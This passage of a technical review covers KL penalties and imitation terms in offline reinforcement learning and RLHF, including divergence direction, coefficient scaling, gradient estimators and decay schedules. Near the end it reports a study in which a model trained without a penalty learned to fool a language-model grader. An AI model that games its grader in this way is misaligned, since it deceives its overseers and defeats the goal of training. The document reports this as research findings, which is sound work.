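Theory for forward KL has developed more slowly. Researchers already knew that under reverse KL, the data needed to come within ε of the best regularized objective can grow in proportion to 1/ε. For forward KL, the best earlier result was 1/ε². Zhao and colleagues prove a rate of about 1/ε, also under single-policy concentrability, so halving the error takes roughly twice as much data instead of four times as much. When the penalty is weak, the rate goes back to 1/ε². The objective includes the penalty, so the result doesn't establish how fast the policy's actual reward improves.

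The paper's algorithm assigns a reward of zero to any action missing from the data, so it doesn't rely on forward KL to exclude such actions. For an action that appears N times in the data, it subtracts an uncertainty term proportional to 1/√N from the average reward. In the three-action example, these adjustments remove the false 5.0 before the divergence is applied. The uncertainty term also shrinks as the data grow, whereas a divergence from a fixed reference doesn't depend on the amount of data. With the paper's formula and a 5 percent chance of error, the common action would lead the rare one by about 0.06 to 0.02 after 1,000 examples. After 100,000, the rare action would lead by 0.90 to 0.19.

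Zhao and colleagues also note that some recent fine-tuning methods effectively use forward KL because of how they are implemented. This can happen with a common estimate of reverse KL, u − log u − 1, where u = π_ref/π for a sampled token. Its average over tokens sampled from the policy equals the reverse KL. But if the program differentiates this expression while treating the sampled tokens as fixed, the average gradient is that of forward KL. A paper's code may therefore minimize a different divergence from the one in its formula.

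The direction of the KL divergence affects how varied the policy's responses are. Zhao and colleagues limit the common description of reverse KL as "mode-seeking" to certain kinds of policies. If two responses have the same reward, the ideal policy keeps them in their reference proportions under either direction. The two directions differ when one response has a higher reward, for example when the reference gives each response 50 percent and their rewards are 1.0 and 0.5.

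| β | Lower-scoring response under reverse KL | Under forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 9.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.005% | 4.8% |

Forward KL slows the loss of the second response but doesn't prevent it. If the reward difference is real, developers may want the response to disappear. If the difference reflects a rater's minor preference between two good answers, they lose variety for little benefit. The network's limits can reduce variety further, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicted for reverse KL with a small coefficient. These arguments are about objectives and don't establish how much variety a trained model would regain from a different divergence. Using forward KL alone would also weaken the protection against responses that the reference almost never writes. InstructGPT's two anchors avoid this choice by using both divergences.

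### When every token has some probability

A support constraint for a language model needs a threshold, because no response has a probability of exactly zero. A threshold on the probability of the whole response doesn't work. A sensible answer of 100 tokens, each at 50 percent, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. An answer with nine tokens at 50 percent and one absurd token at one in a million has a probability of about 2 · 10⁻⁹, so any threshold that excludes it also excludes the sensible answer. A threshold for each token would separate the two, but it could also forbid an unusual word that begins a better answer.

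Reverse KL therefore no longer guarantees that unseen actions are excluded when the policy is a language model. It only imposes a finite penalty on them, which a large enough error in the reward can exceed. The argument for chi-squared still holds, since it concerns small probabilities as much as zeros, but the length of responses makes it harder to apply.

Singh and colleagues' objection to a single coefficient carries over most directly to RLHF, where the same β applies to a prompt that asks for a sum and one that asks for a story. The sum has one right answer, and the SFT model may give it nearly all the probability, while the story has many good answers, the best of which may be rare under the SFT model. The BRAC finding that the choice of divergence hardly matters is less likely to transfer, because it was attributed to the lack of variety in robot data within a single state.

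An overconfident reference can't produce the same explosion in a language model. Tokens are discrete, so the penalty has no equivalent of the squared distance that caused the trouble for robots, and choosing a token to which the reference assigns a probability of one in a million adds a penalty of 13.8β. But SFT trains the model only on its examples, as cloning does for the robot. Reinforcement learning can lead the policy into partial responses that the SFT model would never have written, and there the penalty keeps the policy close to SFT predictions that no demonstration has tested.

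## How strong should the imitation term be?

After choosing a divergence, developers must also choose its coefficient, β. The same β, such as 0.1, can impose a strong penalty in one program and almost none in another, because its effect depends on the units of the reward, the length of the responses and how the program averages the loss.

### What the same β does in different programs

The best policy under a reverse-KL penalty depends on the reward only through r/β. Multiplying every reward by ten therefore has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, derives this result for any signal that rates outcomes, such as a reward, an advantage or a win rate. A win rate always lies between 0 and 1, while a reward model's scores have no fixed range, so a β that suits one may not suit the other.

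To see the effect of length, suppose a response has 500 tokens and the policy makes each of them about 2 percent more likely than the reference does. The KL divergence is then about 0.02 nats per token (nats are the unit when the logarithms are natural) and 10 nats for the whole response. That is a large divergence, the same as if the policy kept only the highest-scoring 1 in 22,000 of the reference's responses. The table shows the penalty for this divergence at β = 0.1. Standardizing rewards means subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation.

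| How the program computes the objective | Price of 10 nats, in points of the original reward |
|---|---|
| KL summed over the 500 tokens | 1 |
| KL averaged over the 500 tokens | 0.002 |
| KL summed, rewards standardized in a batch with standard deviation 4 | 4 |
| KL summed, rewards standardized in a batch with standard deviation 0.2 | 0.2 |

A developer who averages only the KL penalty over the tokens would need β = 50 to get the penalty in the first row. Many programs average the whole loss instead, which divides both the reward and the penalty by 500 and leaves their ratio unchanged.

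Standardization can also change the strength of the penalty during training. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0. The standard deviation of the rewards falls from 0.5 when half the answers are correct to about 0.1 when 99 percent are. If the program standardizes the rewards but not the penalty, the penalty for 10 nats equals 0.5 points of reward at first and about 0.1 later, although β is still 0.1. Subtracting the penalty from the reward before standardizing avoids this, because the program then divides both by the same number.

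Offline methods are also sensitive to the scale of the rewards. Kang and colleagues divided all rewards by the gap between the best and worst returns in the dataset and multiplied them by 1,000. This lowered the scores of CRR by 8 percent and CQL by 8.7 percent, but leaving it out lowered IQL's score by 17.2 percent. In all three methods, the effect of at least one setting depends on the size of the Q-values, so the rescaling may simply have moved that setting closer to or farther from its best strength. Kang and colleagues recommend trying both with and without rescaling.

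### Fixed values, targets and multipliers

The simplest choice is a fixed β with normalized rewards. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the original language model's responses. At β = 0.1, a policy could then move 10 nats from the original model for each standard deviation of reward it gained. They kept this scale throughout training, whereas TD3+BC recomputes its divisor in every batch.

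A fixed β does not fix the distance, however. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made the models hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target for the divergence and let a controller adjust β:

e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

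If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 15, the relative error is 0.5. The controller caps this at 0.2 and raises β by 2 percent. At that maximum rate, β doubles in 35 updates and grows tenfold in 117, so a poor initial value matters little in a long run. Ziegler and colleagues used targets of 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for positive text.

A KL target means the same thing at any reward scale, but its effect on each token depends on the length of the text. The continuations in these tasks had 24 tokens, so a target of 10 nats allowed the policy to make each token about 1.5 times as likely as the reference did, on average. Over 500 tokens, the same target would allow the policy to make each token only about 2 percent more likely.

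A Lagrange multiplier is a closely related way to control the distance. The developer sets a limit ε on the KL divergence, and the program updates the coefficient λ by

new λ = max(0, λ + η · (KL − ε))

where η is a step size. If the policy stays within the limit without help, λ falls to zero and the penalty disappears. The steps are absolute amounts, so if all rewards become ten times as large, λ has to climb ten times as far in steps that are no bigger for the same excess. Ziegler's controller works in percentages, so at its maximum rate it needs only 117 extra updates, though it needs more when the KL is less than 20 percent above the target. Neither method can rescue an unsuitable limit, as BEAR's steadily rising coefficient showed.

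Setting the target too high causes a different problem. If the best policy is only 3 nats from the reference and the target is 10, the controller keeps lowering β. This may do little harm if the reward is exact, since moving farther gains nothing. But if the reward is learned, the policy may find responses that the reward model overrates, and the weakening penalty lets it favor them.

Two policies with the same KL divergence, say 10 nats, can also differ greatly in reward. In one test, Ziegler and colleagues knew the true reward function, so they could estimate the highest reward attainable at each KL value. After training on 2 million continuations, their policies were still well below that maximum, although longer training closed most of the gap.

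### ReBRAC's two coefficients

ReBRAC, the extension of TD3+BC that *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* introduced, has one coefficient for the actor and another for the critic. The actor's objective and the critic's target are

maximize  E[Q(s, π(s)) − β₁ · (π(s) − a)²]

target = r + γ · [Q(s′, a′) − β₂ · (a′ − â′)²]

where a′ is the actor's action in the next state and â′ is the recorded one. BRAC had used the same coefficient in both places. The critic's penalty adds up over time. If β₂ is 0.1, γ is 0.99 and the actor always differs from the data by 0.5, each step subtracts about 0.025, and the Q-value falls by about 2.5 in the long run.

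The two coefficients also have different units. ReBRAC normalizes the Q-values in the actor's objective, as TD3+BC does, but not in the critic's target. For the AntMaze tasks, the researchers multiplied all rewards by 100. This didn't change the balance between the Q-values and the imitation term in the actor, but it made any given β₂ count for a hundredth as much in the critic.

ReBRAC scored much higher than TD3+BC, even when the researchers tuned both in the same way. The average score rose from 70.3 to 81.2 on the simulated walking and running robots, from 28.7 to 76.8 in AntMaze, and from 49.9 to 58.6 on tasks with a simulated hand. Using separate coefficients for the actor and critic accounts for very little of this gain. In tests that removed one component at a time, the full method averaged 72.2 over all the tasks, a version with the best single coefficient for both networks averaged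 71.6, and a version without the critic's penalty averaged 71.5. The average fell to 11.4 without the actor's penalty and to 38.0 without layer normalization in the critic.

Tuning the coefficient improved scores more than splitting it did. In the same code, TD3+BC averaged 52.2 with one coefficient for all tasks and 58.3 with the coefficient tuned for each dataset. ReBRAC's best values of β₁ on the walking and running robots ranged from 0.001 to 0.1, even though the method normalizes the Q-values.

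To measure how much this tuning matters, the researchers calculated the score a developer could expect from training policies with randomly chosen settings, testing a few in the simulator and keeping the best.

| Tasks | Method | 1 policy tested | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running | IQL | 65.0 | 69.9 | 72.9 | 73.6 |
| Walking and running | ReBRAC | 62.0 | 70.6 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
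| AntMaze | IQL | 29.8 | 38.0 | 48.7 | 53.2 |
| AntMaze | ReBRAC | 67.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 79.9 |
| Simulated hand | IQL | 53.1 | 53.5 | 53.9 | 54.1 |
| Simulated hand | ReBRAC | 44.1 | 53.2 | 57.8 | 58.6 |

A developer who can test only one policy would do better with IQL on the hand tasks, where its settings hardly matter. ReBRAC needs about ten tests to approach its published scores. These figures depend on which settings the researchers included, since a grid with more bad values lowers the expected score of a randomly chosen setting.

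### Choosing a coefficient without a simulator

Each of those tests requires running a policy. Someone with only a fixed dataset, say of medical treatments, can't try ten policies on patients to see which coefficient was right. The critic's value estimates are also a poor guide, because they tend to be too high for policies that have moved too far from the data.

The best strength seems to depend partly on the quality of the data. In *Expert or Not?*, Asadulaev, Karray and Takac (2025) trained TD3+BC with 12 values of its weight α. Raising α, which weakens imitation, improved scores on poor datasets but lowered scores on good ones or left them unchanged. ReBRAC's best values of β₁ for the Hopper robot fit this pattern: 0.001 for random data, 0.01 for data from a half-trained policy and 0.1 for expert data. But for Walker2d, the best value was 0.01 for both random and expert data. The tuned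 version of TD3+BC did best with the strongest imitation on random Hopper data, although it learned so little there that the result may be due to chance.

Developers often don't know who produced their data or how skilled those people or programs were. Asadulaev and colleagues therefore propose a score that estimates data quality without training a policy. They first train a Q-function for the behavior policy, using only recorded next actions in its targets. In each recorded state they then pair random actions a′ with recorded actions a, at a cost of

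Q(s, a′) − (a′ − a)²

The score, called the Bellman–Wasserstein distance, is based on the lowest average cost of such a pairing. Computing it takes about 10,000 updates on a single consumer graphics card. The score rose with data quality across seven quality levels for each of three simulated robots. It also predicted the combined performance of several offline algorithms better than the average reward, Q-value or advantage in the data did.

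The method still relies on extrapolation, because the Q-function has to estimate the values of random actions and an expert's dataset contains almost none. The formula also lowers the score as recorded actions move away from random ones, so the score's rise with dataset quality probably comes from higher Q-values. Q-values depend on the units of the reward, so the score is more useful for ranking datasets from one task than for comparing tasks. Using the score to set α would still require finding out, on tasks with a simulator, which α goes with which score.

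Language model developers are better placed to choose the coefficient β because they can sample responses from models trained with several values and ask people to rate them. Ouyang and colleagues did this for InstructGPT and found the best ratings at β between 0.01 and 0.02, with poor results at both 0 and 2. The choice of β mattered even though a loss on pretraining text also anchored the model.

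### Published coefficients for language models

More recent values of β come from training on problems with checkable answers. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) uses four values to train 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on competition mathematics, and a single, much lower value to train a smaller model on number puzzles.

| Source | Task | Reward | β | KL convention |
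|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | News summaries, up to 75 tokens | Reward model, variance 1 | 0.1 | Summed over the response |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Reddit summaries, up to 75 tokens | Reward model, variance 1 | 0.03 | Summed over the response |
| Ouyang and colleagues | General requests | Reward model | 0.01 to 0.02 rated best | Log-ratio of the whole response |
| Shah and colleagues | Mathematics, up to 1,024 tokens | Correct or incorrect | 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1; lower was better | Summed over the response |
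| Shah and colleagues | Number puzzles, up to 4,096 tokens | Checked by a program | 0.005 | Summed over the response |

The coefficients in this table aren't directly comparable, so they don't establish a trend toward weaker penalties. InstructGPT's 0.02 is close to the 0.03 used for Reddit summaries, but the responses differed in length and the reward models may have used different scales. In the last two rows, the penalty also isn't needed to protect against a flawed reward model, so a lower coefficient is less risky.

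When the reward is 0 or 1, β has a definite meaning, because the best policy's odds of a correct answer are the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp(1/β). If the reference solves a problem half the time, the best policy solves it 73 percent of the time at β = 1, 97 percent at 0.3 and almost always at 0.1. If the reference solves it once in 1,000 attempts, the best policy's success rates at the same values of β are 0.3, 2.7 and 96 percent. A coefficient that hardly limits the policy on easy problems can therefore keep it from solving most hard ones, which fits the finding that lower values did better.

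The coefficient β also has a different effect if the reference policy moves. Zhang penalizes distance from the recent copy of the model that generated the training data, so β limits how far the policy moves in each step but not how far it moves in total. The total distance can keep growing, as it does in repeated rounds of reward-weighted fine-tuning.

### How the estimate of the KL changes the gradient

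Even if two programs use the same β, reward scale and reference, they may still apply different penalties, because most of them only estimate the KL divergence. An exact calculation needs both models' probabilities for every word in the vocabulary at each step, which takes a lot of memory, as *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) points out. Programs therefore use only the tokens that the policy has sampled. The two most common estimates for a sampled token are

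K1 = log(π/π_ref)

K3 = π_ref/π − 1 − log(π_ref/π)

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, A and B. The reference gives each 50 percent, and the policy gives A 80 percent and B 20 percent.

| Estimate | When the policy samples A | When it samples B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0.19 |
| K3 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| K1 with negative values set to zero | 0.47 | 0 | 0.38 |

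K1 and K3 both average to the true divergence, but K3 varies less from sample to sample. AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for RLHF research, uses the remaining version, which also varies less than K1 but doubles the average penalty here.

Other programs limit the log-ratio of a response to between −τ and τ. Tang, Chen and He (2026) prove in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that a smaller τ reduces sampling noise but leaves a mismatch with the intended objective that more data cannot remove. If τ is 10, a response with a log-ratio of 30 gets the same penalty as one with a log-ratio of 10, so the penalty no longer discourages the policy from moving farther.

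An estimate with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. When training changes the policy, the average changes because both the estimate for each token and the chance of sampling that token change. Subtracting the estimate from the reward, as PPO does in RLHF, treats it as a fixed number and captures only the change in sampling. GRPO, a popular algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt instead of training a critic, puts the K3 estimate in the loss. This differentiates the estimate with the sampled tokens held fixed, so it captures only the change in the estimate for each token.

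The next table gives the average gradient with respect to token A's score in the two-token example. A positive gradient moves the policy back toward the reference. The last column shows what happened when Shah and colleagues trained language models with each version.

| Version | Average gradient | Training on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reverse KL | 0.22 | not tested |
| K1 in the reward | 0.22 | Stable |
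| K1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.08 | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | 0.30 | Stable |

Only K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient, a result Shah and colleagues credit to Tang and Munos's *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025). The gradient of K1 in the loss averages to zero, so it adds noise without keeping the policy near the reference. With K3 in the reward, the gradient in this example has the wrong sign, so the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference. Shah and colleagues saw partial or complete collapse with K3 in the reward at every β they tried, and they suggest that its high bias and variance are the cause.

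K3 in the loss follows the gradient of forward KL token by token, so it leaves out how an early token affects later departures from the reference, which K1 in the reward includes. Wu and colleagues drew the same distinction between policy regularization and a value penalty.

At β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B trained with K1 in the reward scored 6 percent higher on mathematics than with K3 in the loss, and 19 percent higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which were not part of the training. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were 16 percent on mathematics and 4 percent on the sciences. The correct gradient may not explain all of these gains, because forward and reverse KL differ in strength at the same β. The lowest β in the comparison was 0.05, so K3 in the loss might have done better with a smaller one.

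None of the four versions has the correct gradient when the responses come from an older copy of the policy, as they do in large training runs that generate and learn at the same time. According to Tang and colleagues, *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (2025) also analyzes this bias and traces it to programs that don't reweight the old samples to match the current policy. Shah and colleagues tested this kind of training on the number puzzles with β = 0.005. It was unstable without a penalty, but either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss made it stable. The coefficient is small, but the penalty adds up over a long response. In a response of 4,096 tokens, a divergence of 0.02 per token adds up to 82 nats, which lowers the reward by 0.41 points.

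## What does the term cost at the end of training, and can it be removed?

The program subtracts the KL penalty only during training, so a penalty of 0.41 points does not mean that the trained policy earns 0.41 points less. The developer instead loses the reward that the policy gives up to keep the penalty small. The part of this loss that remains after training has converged is the asymptotic cost, and an upper bound on it follows from a short argument.

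### An upper limit on the lost reward

Let π_best be a policy with the highest possible expected reward, and let π_opt be the policy that maximizes the reward minus β times the reverse KL. Under this penalized objective, π_opt does at least as well as π_best:

E_opt[r] − β · KL(π_opt, π_ref) ≥ E_best[r] − β · KL(π_best, π_ref)

A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the one on the left keeps the inequality true. Rearranging then gives

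E_best[r] − E_opt[r] ≤ β · KL(π_best, π_ref)

The lost reward is at most β times the divergence of the best policy from the reference. The exact loss is smaller. It follows from an identity in the first section, which Zhang also states: any policy falls short of the penalized optimum by β times its KL divergence from π_opt. Applied to π_best, this gives

E_best[r] − E_opt[r] = β · [KL(π_best, π_ref) − KL(π_opt, π_ref) − KL(π_best, π_opt)]

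Suppose one response earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and the reference policy produces the rewarded response with probability 0.01. The policy that maximizes expected reward always gives that response, so its KL divergence from the reference is log 100, or about 4.61.

| β | Probability of the rewarded response at the optimum | Reward lost | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.93 | 2.30 |
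| 0.2 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 0.004 | 0.46 |

The limit on the loss falls in proportion to β, but the actual loss falls much faster once β is low enough. In this example, the rewarded response reaches a probability of 50 percent at β = 1/log 99, about 0.22.

When several responses tie for the highest reward, the limit on lost reward depends on their total probability under the reference. If correct answers in all their wordings make up 30 percent of the reference's responses, a policy that always answers correctly has a KL divergence of at least log(1/0.3), about 1.2. With β = 0.1, the term can then reduce the reward by at most 0.12 points. If the reference never produces a correct answer, the divergence is infinite and the limit gives no guarantee.

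Forward KL instead limits the loss in reward to β, even if the reference never gives the best response. This is because its best policy is β · π_ref/(λ − r), where λ is at least as large as the highest reward, and the average of λ − r under this policy is exactly β. Forward KL may still lose more than reverse KL. In the example at β = 0.1, it loses 0.099 points and reverse KL loses 0.004, because forward KL keeps some probability on every response that the reference gives. When a penalty applies separately to each step of a long task, these losses can add up.

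### Slow learning and failed training

A run can also end with too little reward because it learned slowly. Let q be the probability of the rewarded response in the example. Raising q increases the expected reward at a constant rate of 1, and the penalty reduces that rate by

β · [log(q/(1 − q)) − log(0.01/0.99)]

At β = 0.1, the penalty does not reduce the incentive at the start, but it cancels 0.46 of it, nearly half, when q reaches 50 percent. The policy still ends at 99.6 percent. A developer who stops the run early could mistake this delay for a permanent loss. The average of 83 million steps that the Atari baseline needed to catch up with DQfD also measures speed.

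Training can also fail to find a good policy that the objective allows. Removing a penalty never lowers the best attainable reward, so when a run without the penalty ends with a lower reward than a run with it, the run without it missed a better policy that was available. The AlphaStar agents trained without the KL penalty are an example, at least for the length of those runs.

To help tell these cases apart, the developer can continue the run twice from the same point, once unchanged and once with a lower coefficient. If the score rises only with the lower coefficient, the term was probably limiting the reward.

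### Fading demonstrations and teachers

The simplest way to avoid a permanent cost is to shrink the coefficient on a fixed schedule. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, did this for a simulated five-fingered hand that had to move a ball, turn a pen, open a door and hammer in a nail. Their method, demonstration augmented policy gradient (DAPG), first clones 25 demonstrations per task. It then adds a term to the reinforcement learning update that raises the probability of the demonstrated actions, with this weight in iteration k:

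0.1 · 0.95^k · (largest advantage among the policy's recent actions)

Rajeswaran and colleagues keep using the demonstrations after cloning because different parts become useful at different times. The cloned policy could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. Once practice had made the grip reliable, the policy could learn the swing from the demonstrations. The demonstrated actions are at least as good as the policy's own at first, but they would bias the update once the policy is about as good as the demonstrator. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore shrink the weight on the demonstrations by the factor 0.95^k, which halves about every 14 iterations.

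DAPG reached a 90 percent success rate after 30 to 55 iterations, or about three to six hours of robot time. Without demonstrations, the hand needed 146 to 880 iterations, even with rewards carefully designed to guide it. By the time DAPG succeeded, the factor 0.95^k had fallen to between 21 and 6 percent of its initial value. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that the exact values of 0.1 and 0.95 mattered little, but they report no runs that kept the weight constant or removed the term early. On the tasks in *Dexterous Imitation Made Easy* (2022), reinforcement learning after cloning achieved high success rates with and without DAPG's term, so a cloned starting point is sometimes enough.

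Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did compare schedules. Their student learns from an earlier agent, the teacher, instead of from people. The loss includes the cross-entropy between the teacher's and the student's action probabilities in the states the student visits. This term has the same gradient as a forward KL. They trained on 30 tasks in a simulated 3D world and scored the agents on a scale where 100 is human level. The teacher was a small network that scored 39.7 after 10 billion frames of its own training, and the student was a larger network.

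| Weight of the teacher term | Score after 1 billion frames | After 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Constant at 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Constant at 2 | 39.6 | 40.8 |
| From 1 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 41.3 | 59.4 |
| From 1 to 0 over 2 billion | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| From 1 to 0 over 4 billion | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| From 2 to 0 over 1 billion | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| From 2 to 0 over 4 billion | 39.2 | 50.3 |

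With a constant weight on the imitation term, the student ended barely above its teacher and about 11 points below a student trained without a teacher. Another 9 billion frames added only 1.2 points, so slow learning doesn't explain the gap. Among the older experiments, this is the clearest measurement of a loss in asymptotic performance.

The last row is harder to explain, because the student trained for 6 billion frames after the imitation weight had reached zero and still did no better than a student that never had a teacher. Perhaps it had already settled into the teacher's habits. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that the weight should fall quickly, but none of their fixed schedules reached zero before 1 billion frames, so the comparison doesn't show how early is too early.

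In another experiment, a program chose the schedule for the imitation term's weight. It trained several agents in parallel, and from time to time an agent copied the network and settings of a better one, sometimes with small changes. The weight became negligible after about 2 billion frames, and the student reached a score of 56.9, close to the best fixed schedules, without a separate search for a schedule.

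### Loosening TD3+BC after the critic has learned

Removing the cloning term is riskier in TD3+BC because the term also keeps overrated actions out of the critic's training targets. Beeson and Montana (2022), in *Improving TD3-BC*, reasoned that a critic trained on actions near the data may become accurate enough to estimate the value of actions slightly farther away. They put the coefficient on the cloning term, where the original setting corresponds to 0.4. After a million training steps, they cut it to 0.08, stopped updating the critic, and trained the actor for another 250,000 steps. With the critic frozen, the actor's new actions can't inflate the value estimates.

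| Dataset | 0.4 throughout | Cut to 0.08, critic frozen | Cut to 0.08, critic still learning | 0.08 from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half-trained policy | 56.6 | 100.1 | 100.8 | 14.8 |
| Walker2d, half-trained policy | 83.3 | 89.1 | 48.8 | 5.0 |
| HalfCheetah, half-trained policy | 48.5 | 55.3 | 55.7 | 55.9 |
| Walker2d, half-trained and expert | 110.4 | 112.7 | 3.9 | 22.6 |
| Hopper, half-trained and expert | 101.6 | 69.3 | not reported | not reported |

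On the first Hopper dataset, the original coefficient of 0.4 had reduced the score the policy could reach by almost half. Training longer with that coefficient raised the score only to 62.5, so the gain came from weakening the imitation term. But when Beeson and Montana used the same low coefficient from the start, it scored less than half as much as the two-stage method on six of the nine datasets they tested. The Walker2d results show why they froze the critic. When the critic kept learning after they lowered the coefficient, the score on the mixed data fell from about 110 to 3.9.

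The cut also hurt performance on three datasets that contained expert play, including the mixed Hopper data in the table. Beeson and Montana suspect that the critic could not generalize beyond the narrow range of actions in those datasets. They went back to 0.4 for all three after seeing the scores in the simulator, which cannot be done with logged data alone.

During online fine-tuning after offline training, the coefficient decayed from 0.4 to 0.2 over 245,000 steps while the critic learned from new experience. Most policies improved with few sudden drops in performance. The exception was again Hopper with mixed data, which took nearly the whole period to stabilize.

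### Forgetting skills before they pay off

An experiment in Minecraft shows most clearly what can happen without the term. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes an agent that learned to play by behavior cloning from about 70,000 hours of online videos. The researchers then trained it on videos of the early game, and finally used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, which usually takes skilled players more than 20. The agent earned a reward for each item on the way, from logs to the pickaxe.

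The loss for the last stage included

ρ · KL(π_pretrained, π)

where π_pretrained is a frozen copy of the cloned policy. This is a forward KL. The coefficient ρ started at 0.2, and the program multiplied it by 0.9995 after every iteration, so it halved about every 1,400 iterations. Judging by the batch sizes listed in the paper, a full run had roughly 57,000 iterations, and ρ fell to a hundredth of its initial value in about the first sixth.

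With this schedule, the agent made iron pickaxes in more than 80 percent of episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent. Without the KL term, its progress stalled after 100,000 of about 1.3 million episodes, and it obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. The researchers attribute this to forgetting. The cloned policy was trained on examples of people smelting iron, but smelting brings no reward until the agent has the ore, a furnace and fuel. While reinforcement learning improves the first steps, it also changes the network, which can lose later skills that have not yet brought any reward. The KL term preserves those skills until the agent gets far enough to use them. AlphaStar's aircraft strategies posed a similar problem, and ForgER failed in Lunar Lander when it dropped good demonstrations right after pre-training.

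The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers had the resources for only one run per setting, and the run without the KL term used a learning rate about seven times lower. At the normal rate, an agent trained without the term did not even learn to collect logs. The researchers suspect that the term also prevents damaging updates early in training, when the value estimates are still poor, so part of its benefit may have little to do with later skills.

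A high constant coefficient on the imitation term kept the agent from maximizing reward, and a low one failed to protect its skills, though no scores are given for either. A decaying coefficient protects those skills early in training. As it approaches zero, so does the reward lost to the term.

### Language models trained without the penalty

Developers who train language models on problems with checkable answers have dropped the KL penalty altogether. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) cites several papers that argue for this, including the one that introduced DAPO, a modified version of GRPO. Their reason is that a model naturally moves far from where it started as it learns to write long chains of reasoning.

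Such methods need other ways to keep training stable. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists clipping and dynamic sampling among them. Clipping compares a token's probability with its probability under the policy that wrote the response, and removes the incentive to push the ratio outside a set range. In NVIDIA's version of DAPO's rule, that range is 0.8 to 1.4, and the higher upper limit helps unlikely tokens become more common. Dynamic sampling skips problems that the model always or never solves, because they provide no signal. Clipping limits each update, but the policy can still move any distance from the original model over many updates.

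*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compares training with and without the penalty on grade-school mathematics, where a rule checked the answers. A model with 0.5 billion parameters solved 52.1 percent of the test problems without the penalty and 44.2 percent with it. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 72.9 percent without it and 72.4 percent with it. The penalty's coefficient, β = 0.05, came from other experiments and was not tuned for this one, so a smaller value might have closed the smaller model's gap. When a language model graded the answers instead, the larger model trained without any protection against reward hacking learned to fool the grader and solved only 1.9 percent of the problems.

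Even with rule-checked answers, training without the penalty lost some of its early gains on the hardest problems. In a set of harder competition problems, accuracy on the most difficult fifth rose from 11.7 to 15.2 percent in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3 percent by step 1,000. Accuracy on the easiest fifth kept improving. Ackermann and colleagues did not train with a KL penalty on these problems, so it is unknown whether one would have prevented the decline.

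### Moving the reference instead

A developer can also keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference policy. According to the survey, the method ProRL does this because ordinary training stalls after a few hundred steps, when the accumulated divergence from a fixed reference begins to dominate the objective. ProRL copies the current policy into the reference and restarts the optimizer to clear its averages of past gradients. The penalty's contribution to each token's gradient is proportional to π_ref/π − 1, so it is zero immediately after each copy.

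*Scaling Up RL* describes the same technique in a long run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and β = 0.0001. Late in the first stage, training became unstable and validation scores fell. After a reset, the model improved again in a second stage with otherwise unchanged settings. Several later resets coincided with new data, a changed reward or more responses per problem. Even the first reset restarted the optimizer as well, so the recovery doesn't show that the old reference had been preventing improvement.

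The limit on how much the term can lower the score gives another reason for doubt. An exact reverse KL over the whole response, with β = 0.0001, could lower it by at most 0.0014 points, even if the reference solved the problem only once in a million attempts. But NVIDIA used the K3 estimate, and with K3 in the loss the gradient is that of a forward KL at every token. The limit is then β per token, or about 0.8 points over a response of the maximum 8,000 tokens. The actual reduction must be far smaller, since few tokens decide whether an answer is correct, but such a penalty can hold training back more than its coefficient suggests.

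The NVIDIA researchers kept the penalty because they found it stabilized training and preserved variety. They think the case for dropping it applies mainly to models without supervised fine-tuning. Their own model could already write coherent reasoning, an ability it could have lost without the penalty.

### Why resets differ from a smaller coefficient

In theory, resetting the reference only weakens the penalty, as repeated rounds of reward-weighted fine-tuning do. Each round multiplies the policy by exp(r/β), so k rounds, each run to its optimum, produce the same policy as one round with coefficient β/k. In the example with one rewarded response, five rounds at β = 0.5 raise its probability from 1 percent to 6.9, 35.5, 80.3, 96.8 and 99.6 percent, and one round at β = 0.1 reaches the same final value.

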